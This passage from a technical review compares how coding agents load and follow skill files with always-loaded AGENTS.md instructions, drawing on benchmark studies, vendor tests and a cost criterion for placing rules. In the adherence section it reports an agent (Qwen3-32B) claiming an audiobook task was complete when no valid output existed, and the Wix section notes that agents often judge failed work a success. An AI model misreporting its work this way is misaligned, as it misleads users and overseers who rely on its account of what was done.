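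Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that records the agent's confidence as well as its failures. No published experiment seems to do this for skills. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the skill, its description and the rest of the library stay the same.

| Test | If confidence suppresses loading | If loading ignores need |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the tasks an agent fails without the skill by its stated confidence | It loads less often as confidence rises | It loads about equally often throughout |
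| Show the agent its own recent failures on similar tasks | It loads more often, if its confidence falls | No change |
| Tell the agent that mistakes are expensive | It loads more often | No change |

Barkan and colleagues' experiment with contracts suggests that the second test is practical. After seeing its own results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, which was the right proportion, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. It would be informative to test both kinds of model, because only the kind that responds to its failures would be expected to load more skills. The agent would have to see its results without any hint about skills, since a hint alone could raise the loading rate.

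Wu and Xiao's vocabularies would also suit such an experiment. A researcher could put all the definitions in one skill, describe it as a glossary for the trading desk so that the description matches every question equally well, and let the agent decide when to load it. If the agent loaded the glossary for invented words but not for familiar words with new meanings, its decision would probably depend on whether a word seemed unfamiliar. If it loaded the glossary equally often for both, the missed loads on redefined words would need another explanation.

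## What can still go wrong after the agent has chosen a skill?

An agent can choose the right skill and still get no benefit from it. It may send a load request that the harness rejects, load the skill but not follow it, or follow the skill and fail because its advice is bad. Each problem needs a different fix, but a user who sees only the failed task can't tell which one occurred. In the chain of probabilities from the first section, a rejected request lowers the loading rate, while poor following and bad advice reduce the benefit of each load.

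### Load requests that the harness rejects

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) describes a SkillsBench run in which Qwen3-32B identified the relevant skill on its first turn. The model put its analysis, plan and load request into one action, but the harness accepted only single-field actions. It rejected the whole action as malformed, and the model carried on without the skill. In GLM-5's cruise-controller run, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found a load call or file read for only one of the three skills in the model's plan.

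A rejected request may be the easiest of these failures to fix. A harness could accept the load and ignore the extra fields, or return an error that explains the correct format. Lin and colleagues instead recommend training models to load skills. They give one example of a malformed request but no count, so it is unclear how much a more tolerant harness would raise Qwen3-32B's low loading rate.

### Skills that agents load but don't follow

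Lin and colleagues measured loading and following separately for six models on 86 SkillsBench tasks. The agents started with no skills, not even the benchmark's own, and a language model then wrote skills from their earlier attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and could not see the names of the tested models. It drew up a fixed list of instructions from each loaded skill and checked whether the agent had followed them. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

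| Model | Runs in which it loaded a skill | Followed, as a share of those runs | Loaded and followed, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% |

Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them less than half as often. It passed 2.2% of the runs in which it loaded a skill, compared with 17.7% for Opus. Much of that difference must come from general ability, since Qwen passed 4.7% of tasks without skills and Opus passed 25.6%. The 17.7% is also hard to reconcile with the overall pass rate of 27% to 31% that Lin and colleagues report for Opus with these skills, because it would limit that rate to about 21%. They must have counted runs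 or passes differently for the two figures.

In one run, Qwen3-32B had to turn an essay into an audiobook. It loaded a skill that gave one method for producing speech and several alternatives to try if it failed. The first method failed on the next turn because a file was missing. The agent treated the skill as a script to run once and worked for several more turns without trying the alternatives. It then reported that the task was complete, although it had produced no valid audiobook.

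The judge also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely three of the models followed their skills at different points in a run. Opus scored 0.89 just after loading the skill and 0.80 on the last turn. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Qwen3-32B from 0.52 to 0.13. Lin and colleagues conclude that weaker models gradually stop following a skill during a run. But the judge scored each stage only on the instructions that applied to it, so the last score probably reflects mainly whether the agent made the skill's final checks. Weaker models may skip those checks even in short runs.

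Newer models also leave out many steps. Han and colleagues scored each run by the share of a skill's required steps that the agent carried out, giving some steps more weight than others. When GPT-5.5 loaded the relevant skill, it carried out 62.5% of the steps in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex. A model that rarely loads skills can evidently follow them as well as one that nearly always does. GLM-5.1 loaded the skill in only a third of its runs, yet it was one of two models to reach 63.8%, the best result for any model in either harness.

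Agents carry out some of these steps without having read the skill. In Claude Code, the four models that loaded skills least often (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max) carried out 58% to 64% of the required steps after loading a skill. Judging from their averages over all runs, they carried out about 37% or 38% when they hadn't loaded it. That share is surprisingly large, because Han and colleagues had tried to remove any requirement that a strong model would meet unprompted. Loading seems to have added roughly 20 to 27 percentage points, though the tasks differ between the two groups of runs.

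Another approach is to make the steps part of the harness. *SIGIL* (2026) describes a compiler that turns a skill's text into executable harness code. Four models met 26% to 54% of the skills' requirements on average when they worked directly from SKILL.md, compared with 96% to 100% when the skills were compiled. The judge, GPT-5, had access to the structure of the compiled code, so it may have given credit for a step because the code guaranteed it. Near-perfect adherence also helps only if the skill gives the right instructions for the task.

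### How a skill changes the kinds of failure

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what went wrong with and without a skill. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in Codex, attempted 88 tasks in three ways: with no help, with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and with a skill that a model had written from those records. The study varied how many of the earlier attempts had succeeded, giving six versions of each comparison and 528 comparisons in all.

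To classify the runs, they had a language model label a sample of 240 from a pool of 8,135. They merged the 238 usable labels into 12 categories, and a human annotator agreed with 95.8% of the assignments. A language model then sorted the runs in the 528 comparisons into these categories. The next table combines the 12 categories into four.

| Outcome | No help | Records of earlier attempts | Skill |
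|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1% | 55.7% | 61.7% |
| Fault in execution or checking | 37.3% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Out of time, or another limit | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4.8% |

Of the 202 failed runs with a skill, 124 had faults in execution or checking. Jiang and colleagues class the other 78 as invocation, applicability and boundary failures. In about 53 of those, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill, and most of the rest ran out of time. The classification has no separate category for skills with wrong content, so the judge could have counted a failure caused by a faulty instruction as either a fault in execution or misapplied guidance.

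Faults in execution and checking were 13.8 points less common with a skill than with no help, but the success rate was only 2.6 points higher. The last two rows account for the other 11.2 points, mostly as misapplied or ignored skills. Some of these may be the same failures classified differently, because when the record includes a skill, the judge can attribute a mistake to that skill instead of calling it a logic error. The judge did wrongly attribute some outcomes to skills, classifying 10.4% of the runs with no help as successes guided by a skill.

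Skills helped most with setting up software, where failures fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. Errors in the logic of a solution hardly changed (8.3% to 7.4%), and neither did failures to test code by running it (12.5% to 11.7%). The judge also found that skills gave the agent a procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. This makes it more important that the agent follows the skill it has chosen, because a procedure, unlike a fact, is useful only if the agent keeps to it.

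### Skills that make the result worse

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures caused by a skill. (This is not the Dong of *SkillBuffBench*.) They compared runs of the same task by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, keeping the files and tests fixed and changing only the skill. A failure with one skill became a candidate if the agent passed with no skill or with a different skill on the same topic. The tasks came from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of 490 software tasks. For each original skill, they added up to five public skills with similar names and descriptions.

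This method produced 315 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence, and cases where the agent had probably failed only because the tests were too narrow. They then examined the remaining 125 and assigned each a single cause.

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in carrying out the task | 86 | The task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent forgot to multiply by 100 |
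| Work in the wrong place | 24 | The agent put its files where projects of that type usually keep them instead of where the task specified |
| Wrong software environment | 13 | The agent installed another copy of a library and checked its work there, while the tests used the original |
| Skill that did not apply | 2 | A skill for building applications made the agent treat a library-maintenance task as outside its scope |

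In 46 of the 86 faults, the agent did a required part of the task incorrectly, and in 36 it left one out. In the remaining four, the skill's procedure took up so much of the budget that the agent couldn't finish. One omission came from incomplete sample code in the skill. The task required several adjustable settings, including the choice of language model. The sample code had most of them but not the choice of model, and the agent left it out too.

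Only two of the skills were clearly inapplicable, so better descriptions would have prevented few of these failures. A measure such as loaded-skill recall could count many of the loads as successes, since the skills were on the right topic.

In many of the 125 cases, it is uncertain whether the skill did harm. The agent passed without any skill in only 38 of the 125. In the other 87, it passed with a different skill and may well have failed with none. Faults in carrying out the task were the cause in 69 of those 87 cases but in only 17 of the 38, where misplaced work, environment problems and inapplicable skills were together slightly more common.

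Chance could also explain some of the cases. If an agent passes a task half the time, it will fail with a skill and pass without it in a quarter of paired runs, even if the skill has no effect. Reading the logs reduces this risk, but repeated runs would be a stronger check. The study also doesn't show how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues collected failures rather than sampling ordinary use.

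Skills can also waste tokens and time on tasks that the agent passes. The same study found 182 cases in which a skill increased both and more than doubled at least one of them. The length of the skill's text was the main cause in 43 of these cases. In 114, the skill led the agent to do extra work, most often repeated testing or checking of its solution.

Following only part of a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in Claude Code in which an agent had loaded the relevant skill and compared each with a run of the same task and model without skills. They scored how closely the agent followed the skill, based on the steps it carried out (70%) and the prohibitions it respected (30%). Agents that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without skills, while those that scored higher completed more. Han and colleagues suggest that an agent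 may commit to the skill's tools or format and then fail to finish the procedure. But missing steps may not be what causes the failure, since an agent that gets stuck for some other reason will both miss steps and fail the task.

### Telling the failures apart in a log

A developer can narrow down the cause by checking whether the skill's text reached the agent, then comparing the agent's actions with the instructions.

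| What the log shows | What happened | What to change or try |
|---|---|---|
| No load request | The agent didn't try to load the skill | The description, the skill list or the prompt |
| A load request followed by an error, with no skill text | The harness rejected the request | The format the harness accepts, or its error message |
| The skill's text, with required steps missing or contradicted | The agent didn't follow the skill | Clearer steps, or code that enforces them |
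| The skill's text, with its steps carried out, and a failed task | The skill did harm or didn't help | Repeated runs with and without the skill |

Lin and colleagues' judging method is a useful model for the third row. For each instruction, the judge had to quote the action that followed or violated it. The method distinguished doing the opposite of an instruction from omitting it, and had separate labels for steps that didn't apply and steps the agent never reached because the run ended early. For example, a backup method for producing speech doesn't apply while the first method works, but if the first method fails, not trying the backup is an omission.

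An instruction that an agent fails to follow may also be wrong, so *SkillAxe* (2026) proposes two scores. The first measures how well the agent followed each rule. The second restores some credit to the skill when the agent was at fault, so a low second score means someone should rewrite the instructions.

A developer can't tell from one log whether a skill caused harm, because an agent that follows a skill and fails might also have failed without it. The developer has to run the task several times with and without the skill, compare the pass rates, and then look for the point where the runs diverge. Dong and colleagues automated part of this work with GPT-5.5, which picked the same specific cause as the researchers in 111 of 125 cases. GPT-5.5 needed pairs of runs in which people had already confirmed harm, so it can help explain harm but hasn't been shown to detect it.

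Logs can also make loading look more deliberate than it was. In another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 100 skills to choose from. It used the relevant skill in about two-thirds of its runs, but less than 1% of the skills it used were relevant. We would expect roughly these figures if it opened all 100 skills in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest, or if the researchers' software counted skills as used when their files were only listed. A high loading rate in such a log wouldn't show that the agent had recognized the right skill.

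### Why more loading may add little success

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, give a formula that connects the use of skills to their overall effect:

overall effect = (share of tasks with a retrieval) × (effect on those tasks) + (share without) × (effect on those tasks)

Each effect is the pass rate with skills available minus the pass rate on the same tasks with skills disabled. If the effect is small on tasks where the agent retrieved a skill, retrieving skills more often adds little, and if it is negative, doing so can lower the pass rate.

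The tests covered 17 mostly older models on short programming and maths problems. In one sample of 80 programming problems, skills lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 9.1 points on the problems where it retrieved them. The effect was also negative in two other samples. Llama-3.3-70B gained in two of the three samples and lost slightly in the other. The samples are small, and each search put up to three full skills into the context, whether or not they were all relevant. An agent that loads one skill at a time might do better.

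Getting a skill's text into the context more often doesn't seem to make agents follow it better. When Han and colleagues put the full skill into Codex's initial instructions, the models followed it about as well as when they opened the file themselves.

As an invented example, suppose that following a skill raises the chance of success by 20 points, while loading it and not following it lowers the chance by 10. An agent that follows 60% of the skills it loads gains an average of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points per load. If its loading rate rises from 50% to 80% of tasks, its success rate rises by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. If it instead follows the skill in only 30% of the additional loads, each one lowers the chance of success by an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, and the higher loading rate reduces its success rate by 0.3 points.

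## Should the rule be in the context all the time?

An agent can't fail to load a rule that is in an always-loaded file such as AGENTS.md. In one company's test, this worked much better than a skill. But other studies found little benefit from such files, and agents often break rules that have been in their context from the start.

### The Next.js experiment

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) reports the strongest result in favor of always-loaded text. Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Next.js 16 added functions too recent to be in the models' training data, so coding agents wrote incorrect code or used older methods.

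Vercel gave an agent the documentation either as a skill or through an index in AGENTS.md, which listed the documentation files in each folder but not their contents. Vercel compressed the index from about 40 kilobytes to 8 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no loss in the pass rate. Vercel doesn't name the model or the harness.

| What the agent had | Pass rate | Code compiled | Passed style checks | Passed tests |
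|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| The skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| The skill and an instruction to load it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| The index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the agent could choose whether to load the skill, it didn't load it in 56% of cases, and it passed no more often than with no documentation. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project and then load the skill. With that line, the agent loaded the skill in over 95% of cases, and its pass rate rose to 79%.

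The wording of that line mattered. When it said only that the agent must load the skill, the agent read the documentation first, stuck closely to its examples and missed details of the project. In a test on caching, the agent wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first, it made both changes. Vercel gives no pass rate for the wording that only required loading the skill, so it is unclear how often the agent missed such details.

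Vercel offers three explanations for the index's success. The agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up, the information is there on every turn, and the agent doesn't have to choose whether to read the documentation or explore the project first.

### How far to trust the percentages

Vercel doesn't say how many cases it used, but 19 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages in the table. The suite could be larger. If it had 19 cases, the 26 points gained from the instruction are five cases, and the index's further lead of 21 points is four. A sign test on four cases that all changed in the same direction gives p = 0.125, so chance could explain the index's lead over a skill that the agent reliably loads. Its nine-case lead over no documentation would be much less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). Vercel says it used retries to rule out chance variation, but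 it doesn't report their results.

The 56% doesn't fit 19 cases, since 10 would be 53% and 11 would be 58%. The figure may come from an earlier version of the suite, because Vercel reports it before describing a rewrite that removed ambiguous prompts and added functions missing from the training data. It could also be a share of individual runs, including retries.

It is odd that the skill alone brought no gain. If the gain had been proportional to loading, an agent that loaded the skill in 44% of cases would have gained about 26 × 44/95 = 12 points. That is only two or three cases out of 19, so the missing gain may be due to chance. The agent may also have loaded the skill mainly on cases it would have passed anyway, which would fit Su and colleagues' finding that loading hardly depends on need. It may have loaded the skill too late, after it had written the code. Or the instruction to explore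 the project may have helped by itself, in which case the skill contributed less than 26 points. Vercel didn't test that part of the instruction separately. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the share of cases that passed the tests fell from 63% to 58%, but that drop would be a single case.

The index also removed only part of the decision, since it showed the agent which files existed but the agent still had to open the right one. It had two other advantages over the skill. Its eight kilobytes of file names gave the agent far more to match a task against than a skill description does. It also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to the model's memory on any Next.js task. That instruction applies even when the model is confident, so it could help prevent confident errors.

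Testing the index and the instruction separately would show which mattered. The Next.js team has since moved towards the instruction alone. From version 16.2, the documentation comes with the software, and AGENTS.md contains a short directive to read the relevant file before coding. The Next.js documentation still lists skills among its tools for agents, and Vercel recommends them for jobs that a user starts on purpose, such as upgrading to a new version.

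### Ordinary programming tasks

Vercel chose tasks that depended on facts the model was unlikely to know. On more typical programming tasks, always-loaded files seem to help much less.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 tasks from 12 code repositories whose developers had written an instruction file for agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points and files written by models lowered it by 2 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

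The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't, although the repositories whose files mention uv are also the ones set up to use it. Many of the files gave an overview of the repository, as agent developers recommend, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the files they needed sooner.

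*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) directly compared always-loaded text with text the agent could open on demand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 in Codex attempted 17, each task three times per condition.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| On demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

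With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Khatri calculates that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In two of the three repositories, the on-demand files also contained 10 to 18 times as much text as the always-loaded file, so the comparison there reflects differences in the amount of text as well as in how it was delivered.

Khatri examined the failures and found that the agent came close to passing in several runs, and that none of those runs failed because the agent lacked a fact about the repository. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. If the agent's problem is designing or writing the code, instructions can't fix much, however they reach the context.

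The files may still have changed how an agent worked. One repository's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with it always loaded and 1.67 times with it on demand. The comparison includes only four tasks, so the differences could be due to chance. In this repository the on-demand text was the same as the always-loaded text, and there is no sign that the agent did worse when it had to open the text itself.

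### The price of always-loaded text

A 2,000-token index that the model rereads at each of forty steps adds 80,000 input tokens to a run, though providers usually charge less for text they have already processed. Instructions can also add costs beyond those of their own tokens. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, the developers' files averaged only 641 words but raised the cost of a task by about 19% on average across the four models. Model-written files raised it by 20% to 23%. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra searching, testing and reasoning that the files led to.

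Adding a rule can also make a model less likely to follow the others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as to include or avoid certain words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
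| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline occurs because more rules mean more chances to break one. If Sonnet 5 followed each rule independently, its 93.8% with 10 rules would correspond to 99.4% compliance per rule. At that rate, it would follow all 40 rules 77% of the time and all 80 rules 60% of the time. The actual rates were 23.8% and 0%, so compliance with individual rules must have fallen too. The essay also became harder to write as the number of required and forbidden words grew, and few instruction files contain 80 rules that all apply to one answer.

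Models also miss requirements in realistic instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications. The best model on AgentIF satisfied every requirement in fewer than 30% of cases. In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini, a much older model, could apply about 37 word-replacement rules at once with 95% accuracy.

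### Rules that the agent ignores

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that was easy to follow and check. The rule, a line in CLAUDE.md, required Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. Without the rule, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in about 63% of functions, ranging from 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9%. Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0% in the sessions where it wrote code, but it ran in a newer version of the harness.

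The length of the file made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 67.7% with 250 lines and 64.0% with 500. The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference either, nor did a second file that contradicted it. This weakens the case for short files, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with Eliav's results. McMillan measured compliance with a single rule and lengthened the file around it, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to the same essay. The number of rules that apply at the same moment may matter more than the length of the file.

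Compliance did fall as a session went on. In one task, the agent built a dashboard from many small components. It followed the rule in 98% of the component functions in positions 1 to 3, 66% in positions 4 to 15, and 14% in positions 16 to 23. The decline needs a separate test, because McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend.

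An always-loaded rule has a loading probability of 1, but in these results the probability that the agent follows it is well below 1. A skill loaded just before the relevant step might do better, because its text would be more recent. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised compliance by 22.3 points, which gives this idea some support. But neither McMillan nor Khatri compared how often agents follow the same rule when it is always loaded and when they load it at the moment of use.

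### Outdated instructions

A rule that the agent follows has to be correct. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* describes tests that Wix, a website-building company, ran on its own skills and documentation. The tests compared skills with documentation that the agent fetched from the web, so the results don't measure the benefit of always-loaded text, but they do show what happens when guidance goes out of date.

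When building extensions for Wix sites, agents completed 85% of tasks with improved documentation and 78% with skills. On tasks that used Wix's programming interfaces, both groups completed 80%. The agents with documentation were 31% faster, and the agents with skills used 29% fewer tokens.

Small errors in the skills made the agent use many more tokens. One skill included instructions to build a component with a library that the project wasn't set up to use, so the agent had to start again and used 94% more tokens than with the documentation. A missing line in another skill's sample code increased token use by 39%. Where the skills matched the product, they cut token use by 30% to 50%.

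Wix doesn't name the models. The agents also judged for themselves whether they had completed each task, which makes the completion rates doubtful because agents often mistake failed work for success. The token counts don't depend on the agents' judgment.

An error in an always-loaded file affects every session, while the same error in a skill affects only the runs that load it. Vercel's index avoids much of this risk by pointing to documentation that matches the installed version.

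### Rules that apply to every task

Some rules aren't tied to a kind of task that could prompt an agent to load them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at three wasteful habits: rereading code that is already in the context, writing nearly the same script again, and repeating a test without changing the code. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same error each time. These habits accounted for 7% to 23% of the cost of a task, depending on the model and harness.

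Hu and colleagues wrote seven general rules against them, such as reusing saved scripts and running a test again only if something has changed. They wrote the rules as skills but put the full text in the system prompt. They did this because every rule applied to every coding task, so the agent had nothing to select. Keeping the rules always present also made the experiment cleaner.

The rules lowered costs by more than the usual variation between runs in six of eight combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The savings in those six ranged from 7.9% to 41.7%, and success rates hardly changed. The largest saving was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source harness. In Claude Code, whose built-in instructions already discourage some of the waste, the rules saved 13.9% with the same model on one benchmark and made no measurable difference on the other.

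Gloaguen and colleagues found that always-loaded files made tasks more expensive, so the content of the instructions evidently matters more than whether they are always loaded. A file can add cost by leading to more testing or reduce it by discouraging repeated tests. Hu and colleagues also preloaded sets of 23 to 41 narrower rules that models had written from records of earlier runs, but these produced clear savings in only three of the eight combinations.

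The experiment didn't include a condition where the agent had to load the rules as skills, so it doesn't show how much preloading contributed. But an agent probably wouldn't have loaded them, because neither a request for a bug fix nor the work itself would usually indicate that they were needed.

### A criterion for where to put a rule

Suppose a rule applies to a share *f* of tasks, and having its text in the context brings an average benefit of *B* on those tasks. *B* depends on how often the agent would otherwise break the rule, how often the text prevents that, and how much harm a breach does. If the rule is in a skill, the agent loads it with probability *v* when it is needed, and *v* is high only if the agent can see some sign of the need.

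An always-loaded rule saves *fB* per task and a skill saves *fvB*. Keeping the text in the context is therefore better if

f × (1 − v) × B > k

where *k* is the extra cost per task of keeping the full text there, including any harm to compliance with other rules. For a one-line rule, *k* is small, because a skill's description would take up about as much room. The invented examples below set *k* at 1 cent for one line and 12 cents for a text as long as a typical skill.

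| Rule | f | v | B | f × (1 − v) × B | k | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't run the full test suite, which takes 20 minutes | 0.8 | 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.36 | $0.01 | Always-loaded file |
| Check a version number before stating it | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.09 | $0.01 | Always-loaded file |
| How to fill in a PDF form | 0.02 | 0.9 | $2 | $0.004 | $0.12 | Skill |
| A long procedure that the agent rarely sees it needs | 0.05 | 0.1 | $2 | $0.09 | $0.12 | Skill, with a reminder |

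The procedure in the last row is too long to keep in the context, but as a skill it would usually stay unloaded. The author can keep it in a skill and add one line to the always-loaded file saying when it applies. If the line raised *v* from 0.1 to 0.9, it would save 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 = 8 cents per task and cost about 1 cent. Vercel's instruction to load the skill worked this way, and its index more or less did too.

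The criterion also helps explain why the studies disagree. Nearly every task in Vercel's suite required new functions, so *f* was close to 1 and *B* was large. In the repositories that Khatri and Gloaguen et al. studied, *B* was probably close to zero for most of the text, because the agents could find the same information in the code or would have failed for other reasons.

Breaking a rule such as "never delete customer data" could do so much harm that, by the inequality, the rule belongs in an always-loaded file even if it seldom applies. But if agents followed it no more reliably than McMillan's agents followed theirs, more than a third of the breaches would still happen, so the rule also needs a hook or another check in code.

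## What makes an agent load the right skill more reliably?

A skill that is too long or too specialised for an always-loaded file has to reach the agent when it's needed. Developers can improve the skill's description, order the agent to check its skills, have the harness add the skill's text, or let another program choose the skill. They can also test the finished work, which doesn't depend on whether the skill was loaded. The remedies below begin with the ones that rely most on the agent's judgement.

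### Better descriptions

The description "Process CSV files" gives a subject but doesn't specify when to load the skill. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* gives an improved version that lists the operations (summary statistics, added columns, charts and cleaning). It also includes an instruction to use the skill when someone has a CSV, TSV or Excel file and wants to explore, transform or visualise the data, "even if they don't explicitly mention" CSV or analysis. Agent Skills advises authors to phrase the description as an instruction, describe what the user wants instead of how the skill works, and be "pushy" about when it applies. For a skill that never loads, Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* recommends checking whether the description is too generic and whether it includes phrases users would type.

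Agent Skills also sets out a way to test a description:

1. Write about 20 realistic prompts, half of which should make the agent load the skill.
2. Run each prompt three times. A prompt that should load the skill passes if the agent loads it in more than half of the runs, and a prompt that shouldn't passes if the agent loads it in fewer than half.
3. Set aside about 40% of the prompts, and revise the description using only the failures among the rest.
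4. After about five rounds, keep the version that passes the most set-aside prompts.

The most useful negative prompts are near misses. For a skill that analyses CSV files, these could include a request to update the formulas in an Excel budget or to write a script that uploads CSV rows to a database. The improved description above might wrongly load the skill for the first request, since it mentions Excel files and transforming data. Making a description pushier can easily cause false loads like this, so the negative prompts matter as much as the positive ones.

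Five rounds of 20 prompts, with three runs per prompt, take 300 runs, but each run can stop once the agent has loaded the skill or started work without it. The test is better at finding large faults than small ones. A prompt on which the agent loads the skill only 70% of the time still passes in 78% of tests. The set-aside group has only eight prompts, so one prompt changes its pass rate by 12.5 percentage points.

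Anthropic has automated the procedure in a tool called skill-creator. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports better loading on five of six public skills for creating documents, but doesn't give the loading rates before and after. In the AutoBench results, the number of loads varied nearly fourfold between versions of a skill, which suggests that the gains can be large.

An agent may not load a skill even when the skill's description matches the task perfectly. Agent Skills warns that agents typically load skills only for tasks they can't handle alone, so a simple request to read a PDF may not make an agent load a PDF skill. This observation comes from practice, without published measurements. If it's right, a better description will do little when an agent wrongly believes it can manage without the skill.

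### Standing orders to check for skills

Developers can add a short instruction to the system prompt or CLAUDE.md telling the agent to check its skills before it starts. In Vercel's test, such an instruction more than doubled the loading rate, but it named one particular skill. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a general instruction to check for skills, and with 1,000 distractors the agents still loaded nothing in about half of their runs.

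How forcefully a prompt should order a model to load skills depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models. An order written for a model that loaded too few skills may therefore make these models load too many. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". But Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advises users who want more tool use to explain when and why the model should use a tool. Developers should therefore repeat the loading tests when they change models.

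Some instructions are unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations may not cover the rare mistakes that some of the deleted instructions were meant to prevent. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code also warns that Claude overlooks rules in a bloated CLAUDE.md, although McMillan detected no effect of file length on compliance.

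The condition attached to an instruction matters most when the model is confident but wrong. In one sample prompt, Anthropic tells Claude never to make claims about code before investigating "unless you are certain of the correct answer". This exception lets through every mistake that the model is certain about. Another sample prompt, for questions about children's over-the-counter medicines, has no such exception. Claude must take the dose from the product's label, and if it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. The model can recognise such a question however sure it is of the answer. Anthropic notes that looking up the label adds delay and search costs.

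Even a well-worded order works only if the agent remembers it when the condition arises, which may be many steps after it read the order.

### Hooks

A hook can load a skill without relying on the model to choose it, if a developer can tie the skill to an event. For example, a hook could add the text of a database skill to the context whenever the agent is about to edit a database file. The agent would then always have the skill's instructions for those edits, though it might still fail to follow them.

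A weaker kind of hook only adds a reminder. With each user message, it might require the agent to write "yes" or "no" beside every skill and load the ones marked "yes" before starting. The reminder is always recent, unlike an instruction at the top of a long context, and an agent that complies has to consider every skill. But the model still makes each judgement, so a vague skill description or overconfidence can still lead to a wrong "no". The agent would also have to write an answer for every skill each time the user sends a message, even if there are 1,000 of them.

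There is little good evidence on how much reminders help. mcp.directory's *Why Your Claude Skill Won't Activate (2026)* cites a study by Seleznov in which a somewhat vague description lowered the loading rate to 37% even with hooks in place. The figure is second-hand, and its precision is hard to judge without the number of trials, but it fits the idea that a reminder cannot make up for a poor description.

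Whether a hook adds a skill's full text depends on its matching rule rather than the model. Rules that match words in the user's request are likely to miss many cases, as keyword searches did in the study of 34,000 public skills, because requests and skills often use different words. Rules that match file types or commands are more reliable because the harness can identify these exactly.

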